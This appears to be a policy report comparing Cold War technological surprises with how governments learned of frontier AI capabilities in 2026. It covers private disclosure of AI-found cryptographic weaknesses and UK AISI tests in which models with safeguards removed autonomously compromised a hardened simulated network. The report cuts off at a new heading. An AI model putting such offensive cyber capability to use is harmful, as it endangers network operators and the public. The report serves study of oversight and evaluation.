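# How governments and militaries learn of AI capabilities they do not have, and how they respond

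## What does it mean for a state to notice an AI capability it does not have?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Most current ones are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data and that people use to write software, analyse documents or carry out long tasks on a computer. Because their capabilities are general, a company that trains a frontier model often finds out what it can do only by testing it afterwards, whereas a navy that orders a torpedo for one purpose knows roughly what it will get.

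Very few organisations can build a frontier AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs. The American developers that have signed agreements for government testing are all companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

During the Cold War the most advanced military technology usually belonged to a state. In the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a highly classified programme to build aircraft that Soviet radar could not detect. It produced the F-117 stealth aircraft. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research, presents the programme as a model case of surprise. The US government set the requirement, paid for the work and knew about the aircraft long before its rivals did.

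The government has often been late to learn of new AI capabilities. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, the main techniques behind today's models came out of federally funded university labs. Private companies then overtook those labs, while federal spending on AI research levelled off at about $3.3 billion a year. The National Academies describe an Army that increasingly buys innovations and develops fewer of its own. Private research was important before AI too. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of a private telephone monopoly, did a good deal of the early work on modern electronics. But Bell Labs did not have to decide whom to tell about a finished tool for breaking into other people's computers, as an AI company may.

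A government could in principle take over the AI companies. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, gives two practical reasons why the United States has not: up to half of the research staff at frontier labs are foreign nationals, and taxpayers would have to fund data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

### Capability surprise

A capability surprise occurs when an institution discovers that someone else can do something it did not expect or was not prepared for. This report takes the term from the Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise Volume I* (2009). The Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, studied the subject in the summer of 2008. It says such surprises can come from a laboratory breakthrough, a familiar technology that reaches the field faster than anyone expected, or old equipment used in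 a new way.

The "or" in that sentence reflects the Board's distinction between "known" and "surprising" surprises. A known surprise is one that the United States had good reason to expect but failed to prepare for. The evidence is clear, but preparing is expensive and awkward. The Board put cyber attacks, attacks in space and nuclear weapons in this category. A surprising surprise is one that somebody might have anticipated but that lay "buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities", too many for any government to pursue.

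The Board reviewed eighteen past surprises, including Pearl Harbor, Sputnik and China's anti-satellite test. In nearly every case, someone had foreseen the event. Officials had thought the adversary couldn't do it, wouldn't dare, or was still years away. The Board concluded that the real problem was "a failure to decide which ones to act upon, and to what degree".

This finding is weaker than it sounds. If hundreds of forecasts are in circulation, almost any event will match one of them, and a reviewer who already knows the outcome will find it. Someone foresaw Pearl Harbor, but an official in 1941 may have had no good way to pick that warning out from the others. Whether an event counts as "known" or "surprising" therefore depends partly on hindsight.

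AI hacking shows the difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and held it back from general release. Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought it "right about on trend" for a model of its size, after years of public forecasts. By that account it was a "known" surprise, in an area the Board had flagged in 2009. Yet John Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026) describes an administration "caught flat-footed". Both accounts can be right, because people had forecast that some model would eventually have these abilities, but it would be much more useful to an official to know which company would have it and in which month.

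The Board's framework is also limited because all its routes to surprise begin with an adversary. It has no obvious place for a capability that emerges inside a domestic company willing to discuss it. Maria Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) loosen this focus on adversaries in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, arguing that a technology can be so transformative that its effects matter more than who is behind it. But they also make a major response part of their definition of strategic surprise, and they acknowledge that this leaves the label somewhat at policymakers' discretion. Their definition can't be used to study when surprise leads to a response, because under it surprise always does. The simpler definition above leaves that question open.

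### Knowing, understanding, access and possession

Suppose a company finishes a model in January that can find flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. It announces this in March, and the energy minister of an allied country reads the news. The minister now knows the capability exists but doesn't know whether the national grid, which runs older software from a different supplier, is in danger. In April the company gives the grid operator an account. The operator's engineers find thirty flaws in six weeks and learn that the model is very good with one type of equipment and useless with another. In June the company's government orders it to cut off foreign users. The engineers keep what they learned, but they can no longer use the model, and they never had a copy of it. In July a foreign spy steals a copy, and the spy's employers now have a capability they don't yet understand.

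Knowing that a capability exists can take as little as reading a press release. Understanding it means knowing what the model can do, how reliably, against which targets and with how much skilled help. The National Academies describe a similar sequence in organisations that meet a surprise. People notice it and may freeze before they start to collect information and make sense of it. Even the developer may not fully understand the capability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, points out that the labs concede that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and that a good score is not the same as value in an actual operation. So a government that learned everything the developer knew would still have gaps in its understanding.

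Access is permission to use a model that someone else owns and can withdraw. Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Access also varies in depth. RUSI distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. Government testers often receive versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An institution with an ordinary account may therefore see much less of what the model can do.

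Possessing a model means, in practice, having its weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and enough hardware to run them. The developer can't then switch it off remotely. Some armed forces also need possession because classified and disconnected networks cannot connect to a commercial service, as a 2026 article in War on the Rocks notes. Anyone can possess an open-weight model, since its developer publishes the weights for download.

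A state can also have an AI capability without being able to use it yet. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months in model quality may matter little to them.

### Four positions from which to lack a capability

The home state of the company that has the capability is in the strongest legal position, because it can regulate the company, buy from it or restrict its exports. But it may still not know what the company has. Bailey calls the American difficulty "fundamentally an information problem", because the government has no reliable way to understand frontier capabilities as they emerge. It can forbid a release only if it learns of the capability in time.

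An allied state may have friendly relations with the company but has little authority over it. Its ministries, banks and hospitals use the model on the company's terms and only for as long as the home government allows. According to RUSI, the June cut-off showed that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. Such episodes strengthen the case for sovereign AI, in which a state controls the models, computing power and data it depends on. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but it is unclear whether such projects bring real independence.

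A rival state can't count on being told anything, so it has to work from publications, released products and espionage. It can overestimate a capability as easily as miss one. The United States is in this position with China. Public estimates put Chinese open models three to seven months behind the best American ones, but Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

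The remaining position is that of a large firm that depends on other companies' models, or on software that those models can attack. It cannot legislate and has no intelligence service, but it may have something the developer wants, such as widely used software that needs repair. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft all joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations early access to Mythos to find and fix software flaws. In May 2026, Bailey writes, federal agencies were reportedly still pressing for access to the same model, so a bank could have access that parts of its own government lacked.

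An institution can be in several of these positions at once. The US government is the home government for Anthropic's models and a rival government for DeepSeek's. Microsoft develops its own models and has also joined a programme to use another developer's.

### The main agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department and is AI companies' main point of contact in the federal government. Companies take part voluntarily. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent leader in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence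 (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Most documents from 2026 use the older name.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American codebreaking and electronic intelligence service. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA's director the job of deciding which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

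CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and looks after the defence of civilian federal computer systems.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. It used to be called the AI Safety Institute, and RUSI treats the name change as one of several signs that governments now see these models as a national security matter.

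### Awareness lag and response lag

Awareness lag is the time from when a developer first has a capability to when the responsible decision-makers in an institution know of it. Response lag is the time from then until the institution acts on it.

The start of an awareness lag is hard to date exactly. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of such internal models. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the developer for the starting date, if the developer gives one. The developer may also be wrong, since a model can have an ability for some time before anyone thinks to test for it.

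When the awareness lag ends depends on who counts as knowing. Langan Riekhof and Lin count only surprise among decision-makers responsible for the relevant policy, and they note that such people can be surprised even after a warning. Their main example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress through papers and patents. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the surprise to a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, and to a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers would find ways around the shortage of advanced chips. The lag can also continue inside a government if a CAISI evaluator has tested a model but the people who set policy haven't heard the result.

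Response lag depends on what counts as a response. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the Defense Science Board's account, Roosevelt first had the problem studied, at $6,000 a year, and the country lost two years before he moved decisively. The lag was short if the study counts as a response, but about two years if only the Manhattan Project does. AI raises a similar question, since early responses have included summits, voluntary agreements and draft orders. More practical delays often go unrecorded. The United States, for example, doesn't measure how long an authorised defender waits for access to the best available tool, according to the War on the Rocks article.

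## What do earlier technological surprises show?

Awareness lag and response lag are easier to measure for the Cold War than for AI, because both sides have declassified many of their records. Historians can compare what American officials believed about Soviet weapons in a given month with what the Soviet Union actually had. Three of the four cases below come from that period. In the fourth, an AI program surprised China in 2016 and 2017.

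### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan. CIA analysts had been forecasting the date since October 1946, when they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury (2005) remarks in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them. The CIA reissued the mid-1953 estimate five days before the test.

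The analysts erred mainly by underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and the United States and Britain had taken control of sources elsewhere. The analysts also assumed that Western export controls were keeping equipment from Soviet plants. Yet they had good evidence of a large programme. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that the shipments might be enough for Soviet plants to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they trusted their ore estimate over this figure because the two didn't fit.

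They also assumed that Soviet engineers would at best match the American timetable, but those engineers had access to stolen American designs and knew that a bomb could work. The CIA's estimates office also gave the Soviet bomb little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates that it wrote between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

A different organisation, the air force, discovered the test. In 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had given it the job of detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and its patrols were routine by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. The CIA's director reported the first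 signs to President Truman in a memo on 9 September (National Security Archive, 2019). More flights, laboratory analysis and consultations with the British followed, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The awareness lag was therefore 11 days to the first hint and at most 25 to a firm conclusion.

The news spread more slowly inside the CIA. On 20 September, 11 days after the director's memo, the estimates office produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The director later told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly true of the agency's earliest possible date, but its most probable date was nearly four years off.

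### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The main American response was to pursue a far more powerful weapon. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, all hoped its development could be avoided. The commission split three to two against going ahead. Its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum that put the chance of success at better than even, after at least three years' work (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The commissioners warned that American and Soviet programmes together would intensify the arms race. They also doubted that the Super would let the United States destroy much more Soviet territory by 1956 than ordinary atomic bombs would.

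Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. The United States had taken a little over four months to respond.

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov (1996), in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, dates the official project to June 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test. The project began as a response to the United States. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, gave a Soviet agent a description of an American hydrogen bomb design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be about to make major advances. But the American work was still theoretical,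 and Fuchs's papers contained no proof that the main fuel would burn.

It is more doubtful that the United States needed to hurry. It tested a multi-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller weapon of a different design in August 1953, and one resembling the American design only in November 1955. The physicist Herbert York later argued that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up in time, protected by its large stock of atomic bombs. The 1982 essay accepts York's technical case but adds that no president could have waited without severe political damage. That is probably true, but it means domestic politics influenced the speed of the American response as much as Soviet weapons progress did.

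Hardly anyone examined the alternative suggested by two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, which was that the United States renounce the hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union did the same. Neither side would have needed inspectors, because a hydrogen bomb has to be tested before anyone can rely on it and air filters would probably pick up the test. The United States had just shown that it could detect a test from thousands of miles away. The commission gave the idea one sentence in its memorandum. Even the two commissioners who were willing to build the bomb wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, but nobody did. Stalin might well have refused, but the United States used its ability to detect tests only to learn that it was in a race, and did not try to use it to verify an agreement.

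The public announcement probably had an effect in Moscow too. Goncharov (1996), in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that within four days of Truman's directive, a Soviet committee discussed how to advance work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests a connection, though the project was already under way.

The Soviet test also helped to prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending. The danger at the time was smaller than it looked. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. But American officials were right to think that the bomb would change Stalin's behaviour, because it made him more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

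### Flerov and the silent journals

During the Second World War, Soviet leaders were the ones trying to find out about a foreign bomb. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret bomb project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

The inference was clever but may not have mattered much. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, also in The New York Review of Books, leaves open whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Moscow already had better evidence from a British government committee, which had reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent had passed the report to Moscow by October. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that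 nobody acted on it. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the document was a British trick.

Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. If Beria counts as a responsible decision-maker, the awareness lag was about three months. The response lag was almost a year for the small project and almost four years for the crash programme.

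Flerov could infer from American physicists' silence that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got. His method also worked only because they had been publishing freely before they stopped.

### Sputnik, 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The American government had been expecting something like it. The Soviet government had announced in 1955 that it intended to launch satellites. In December of that year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple one by 1958, and in March 1957 it estimated that this could happen before the end of the year. From these estimates, Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, conclude that there was no intelligence failure.

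Their article appeared in the CIA's journal, and the CIA has an interest in showing that it gave warning. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian, said in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that agencies sometimes produce such documents to cover themselves. But he also thought that Eisenhower, by then president, had been well informed. The dated estimates are hard to dismiss.

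Eisenhower misjudged how people would react. In 1955 the army had offered to launch a satellite on its existing Redstone rocket, about a year sooner than the navy could with Vanguard, which was still in development. Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard because it carried better scientific instruments and because a satellite programme that looked civilian would help to establish that any country's satellites could pass over any other's territory. Eisenhower wanted that principle established so that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from space. Several officials told him that being first would bring great prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

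The public had seen none of the secret estimates and knew little about American rocket work. People understood that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit might carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Eisenhower said on 9 October that Sputnik did not worry him "one iota", but few believed him. In December the rocket carrying the first Vanguard satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. The United States put its first satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, with a rocket developed from the army's Redstone.

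The United States responded quickly to Sputnik. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up ARPA (later DARPA). Congress created NASA that July, and in September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars over several years into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. This was a large response to a satellite that did little but transmit a radio signal, and the estimates that had predicted the launch had prompted nothing comparable. Much of the response was useful whatever the Soviet Union was doing. Sputnik helped supporters of federal school funding win in Congress after years of defeats.

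### The bomber and missile gaps

In 1949 American analysts had underestimated the Soviet Union. During the 1950s they overestimated it twice.

The first error was an overestimate of the Soviet bomber force. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted far more of the new Bison long-range bombers than they had expected, apparently because the same aircraft flew past more than once. American analysts went on to project that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200. In the meantime, Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. American intelligence began to correct the error in July 1956, when U-2 spy planes, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union and the photographs showed no Bisons.

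After Sputnik, American estimates allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union built only a few launch pads for its first such missile, which was huge and slow to fuel, and by most accounts had about four ready for use in 1961. The analysts were right that Soviet engineers could build the missile, but they overestimated how many Soviet leaders would choose to build before a better design was ready.

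The error benefited several parties. The air force usually gave the highest figures and would have operated most of the new American missiles. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited, at least for a while, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't publish them without admitting that American planes were flying illegally over Soviet territory.

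Satellite photographs settled the question. In August 1960, an American aircraft caught a capsule of film parachuted from a satellite in the first successful mission of CORONA, a secret photographic programme. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Analysts took another year to revise their estimates, because they needed repeated coverage before they could say that missiles were absent. They put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961 and cut this to between 10 and 25 in September, so it took nearly four years to discover that the Soviet Union did not have the suspected capability.

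Kennedy's administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the original estimate was wrong and the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It would have built some of these anyway, to replace vulnerable bombers and older missiles. But by then the missile program also had contracts, bases and supporters in Congress that no longer depended on that estimate.

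### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Google DeepMind built the program AlphaGo to play Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo beat the European champion in private in October 2015, and DeepMind published the result in January 2016, so the awareness lag for outsiders was about three months. Many specialists had thought a win over a top professional was still a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first, three games to none.

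That July, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, described AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government gave some first-hand support for this view in 2017, when they told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

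But Chinese officials had already started planning. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015 listed AI among their priorities, eight months before the match in Seoul. Several ministries issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016, only two months after Lee's defeat, so officials had probably begun drafting it before the match. The match in Wuzhen can't have shaped the 2017 plan much, since the State Council issued the plan only weeks later. Officials also had other reasons to act, including the reports on AI that the Obama White House published in October 2016.

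AlphaGo probably moved AI up the list of priorities and made ambitious targets easier to defend, but it probably did not create the policy. The people telling the Sputnik story also had an interest in it. Kai-Fu Lee ran a fund that invested in Chinese AI companies, and the professors worked in a field that stood to receive more money. China's response was better judged than the response to the missile gap. A Go program had little or no military use, but the learning methods behind it were important, and China had a large technology industry that could apply them.

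### What the cases have in common

In all four cases people had foreseen the technology itself, as the Defense Science Board found in its review of past surprises. They were wrong about the date, the quantity or the public reaction. Their errors went in both directions. Much of the missile estimate came from ignorance, but the embarrassment of 1949 may also have made later analysts prefer to err on the high side.

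New evidence corrected these errors only when someone was willing to abandon an existing assumption, as happened with radioactive dust and satellite film. The calcium shipments should have had the same effect in 1947 but did not, because the analysts trusted their geological assumptions more than a report from a spy at a chemical works.

Public events produced larger responses than secret reports did. Soviet leaders had left the British report on the atomic bomb unused, but they started a crash programme after Hiroshima. Eisenhower's advisers warned him for years that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite, but Congress created NASA only after the launch, within ten months. The hydrogen bomb is a partial exception because Truman decided in secret to develop it, though he was hurrying to act before a public debate could begin.

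How institutions responded depended heavily on who already had a plan. The air force wanted missiles before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and China's ministries had AI policies before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In 1949, Strauss and his allies were pressing for the hydrogen bomb within weeks of the Soviet test, whereas Fermi and Rabi, who proposed negotiation, had only a few paragraphs written and no lobby. Negotiation may have done so badly because laboratories and senators backed an arms programme, while no agency had the job of working out a test ban.

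Four famous cases can't show how often any of this happens. They are famous because the reaction was so large, so a surprise that officials studied and sensibly ignored would probably not be among them.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

In the 1950s a missile needed a launch pad, a railway line and years of construction, and analysts could count the pads in photographs from the CORONA satellites. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show what the models inside can do, and two similar buildings may hold models of very different ability. Counting models is also less informative than counting missiles, because a company with one trained model can run as many copies as its computers allow.

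An AI developer can also test its systems without leaving physical evidence. The Soviet Union could not test its bomb without putting radioactive dust into the atmosphere, but a company can test a model's hacking abilities on its own computers without anyone outside noticing.

The calcium case applies better to AI. Analysts in 1948 believed export controls were holding back Soviet industry, which helped persuade them that a Soviet bomb was years away. Officials in Washington made much the same mistake about export controls on advanced chips before DeepSeek's release in 2025.

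The Cold War programmes also belonged to states. Truman could not ask Soviet laboratories about their progress, as an American president can ask an American AI company. But he could direct the Atomic Energy Commission to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, whereas a government that wants a frontier model today has to get it from a company with other customers and its own plans. AlphaGo is the closest of the four cases to the present situation in this respect, since a private company built it and deliberately showed it to the world.

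The other large difference is how fast the technology advances. The United States could be wrong about Soviet missiles for nearly four years without great harm because both sides needed years to build them. The same delay would do far more harm with AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, and by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest test network.

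## How does a new AI capability become visible to a government?

A government can hear about a new AI capability from the company that built the model, run its own tests, read what the company publishes, find out through an accident or an attack, or infer it from intelligence. Governments learned of capabilities by each of these routes in 2026. The route made a good deal of difference to who heard first and how much they understood.

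### Private disclosure by the developer

Starting in the summer of 2026, American AI companies privately warned the US government that their researchers had found weaknesses in the cryptographic methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models.

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also produces digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or software. Two older families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to speed up certain calculations. A large enough one could solve these problems, but nobody has built one that big. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and depends on different problems, which researchers think neither kind of computer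 can solve. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

Governments want organisations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption before large quantum computers exist. A foreign intelligence service can copy encrypted messages today and store them until it can read them, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A diplomatic cable sent today that must stay secret for twenty years is therefore already at risk from a quantum computer built in ten. American agencies warned about this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

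The companies' discoveries gave the government a second reason to hurry, because better mathematics might apparently weaken some of the older encryption methods without a quantum computer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

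It isn't clear whether all the companies paused. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats a 5 December joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that they were still running tests. It also quotes a line saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, but in the statement the companies attribute that argument to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They describe their testing in general terms and don't mention a pause, so the statement is weak evidence either way.

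The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a significant threat. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The NSA had put its name to both statements, though ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents them as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam gave ITPro the better explanation that the joint statement was about whether anyone can break well-built encryption now, while the NSA's own warning was about messages that adversaries are storing to read later.

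According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. Its guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. That list may not indicate which algorithms were involved, because Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods had been approved for national security systems, and the NSA did not describe any of them as broken.

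The British government knew more about the discovery than the public did. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and "valid" and related to algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC had either seen enough to judge the mathematics or trusted someone who had. It still kept its deadlines of 2031 and 2035, which Whitehouse considered sufficient. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. NIST, by contrast, promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates.

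Outsiders can't calculate the American government's awareness lag because OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the dates on which they discovered the weaknesses, along with their methods. The companies say only that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The response lag may have been short for the request for a pause, but the public warning came at least two months after the talks began. In between, on 1 October, the NSA announced new post-quantum measures for national security systems and gave quantum computing as the reason. The private disclosures may also have influenced those measures, but there is no public evidence that they did.

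The news also seems to have stayed in a small part of the government. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, requested a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption. The NSA had known for months that companies were making progress on this, but probably nobody had briefed the two members.

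Private disclosure can give a government detailed information before anyone else has it, because the developer can hand over the actual mathematics. But it depends on the developer testing for the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities, and a company that didn't would have had nothing to report. The developer must also be willing to talk to the government in question. A Chinese lab that found the same weaknesses would presumably tell only the Chinese government, if it told anyone.

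The developer decides when to first tell the government about a new capability. After that, the developer and the government share control over when information becomes public. The companies consulted officials on what to publish and when, but VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

Disclosure can also work against a company's interests. These companies told the government about their progress, and the government asked them to stop. Another company that expects the same treatment might delay its report or avoid testing for abilities that it would have to report. These companies did neither, perhaps because they rely on the same cryptography themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

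### Pre-release testing

Government testers who have the model can try their own tasks on it and don't have to rely on the company's description. They may also know things the company doesn't, such as how a particular military network works.

CAISI is the best-known American tester, but the NSA also examines unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public had realised. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Britain's intelligence services also had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through UK AISI's testing, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

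*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by UK AISI on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, which a model can attack without harming anyone, and it is the hardest one the institute has used. Designers often plant a flaw in such ranges, but this network was hardened and had no deliberate way in, so both models had to do original security research to take control. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, less than a security consultant normally charges for a day. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

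The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended, and gaining that access can be one of the harder parts of an intrusion. The result is strong evidence that these models can find and use new flaws cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they could get past an alert security team.

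OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute says its result supports that rating. So the British government may have learned more about whether to believe the company's warning than about a new danger. That is useful because a developer may have commercial reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

This kind of test can give officials little warning of a new capability. The score went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success on every attempt with GPT-6 Astra. Now that two models succeed every time, the range also can't show whether the next one is better.

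Testers can examine only the models that developers give them, and the developer usually decides when. The government then decides who else sees the results. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but foreign governments, companies and researchers could no longer read its findings. Moving more of the testing to security agencies may keep a few officials better informed but leave everyone else knowing less.

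### Public release and benchmark results

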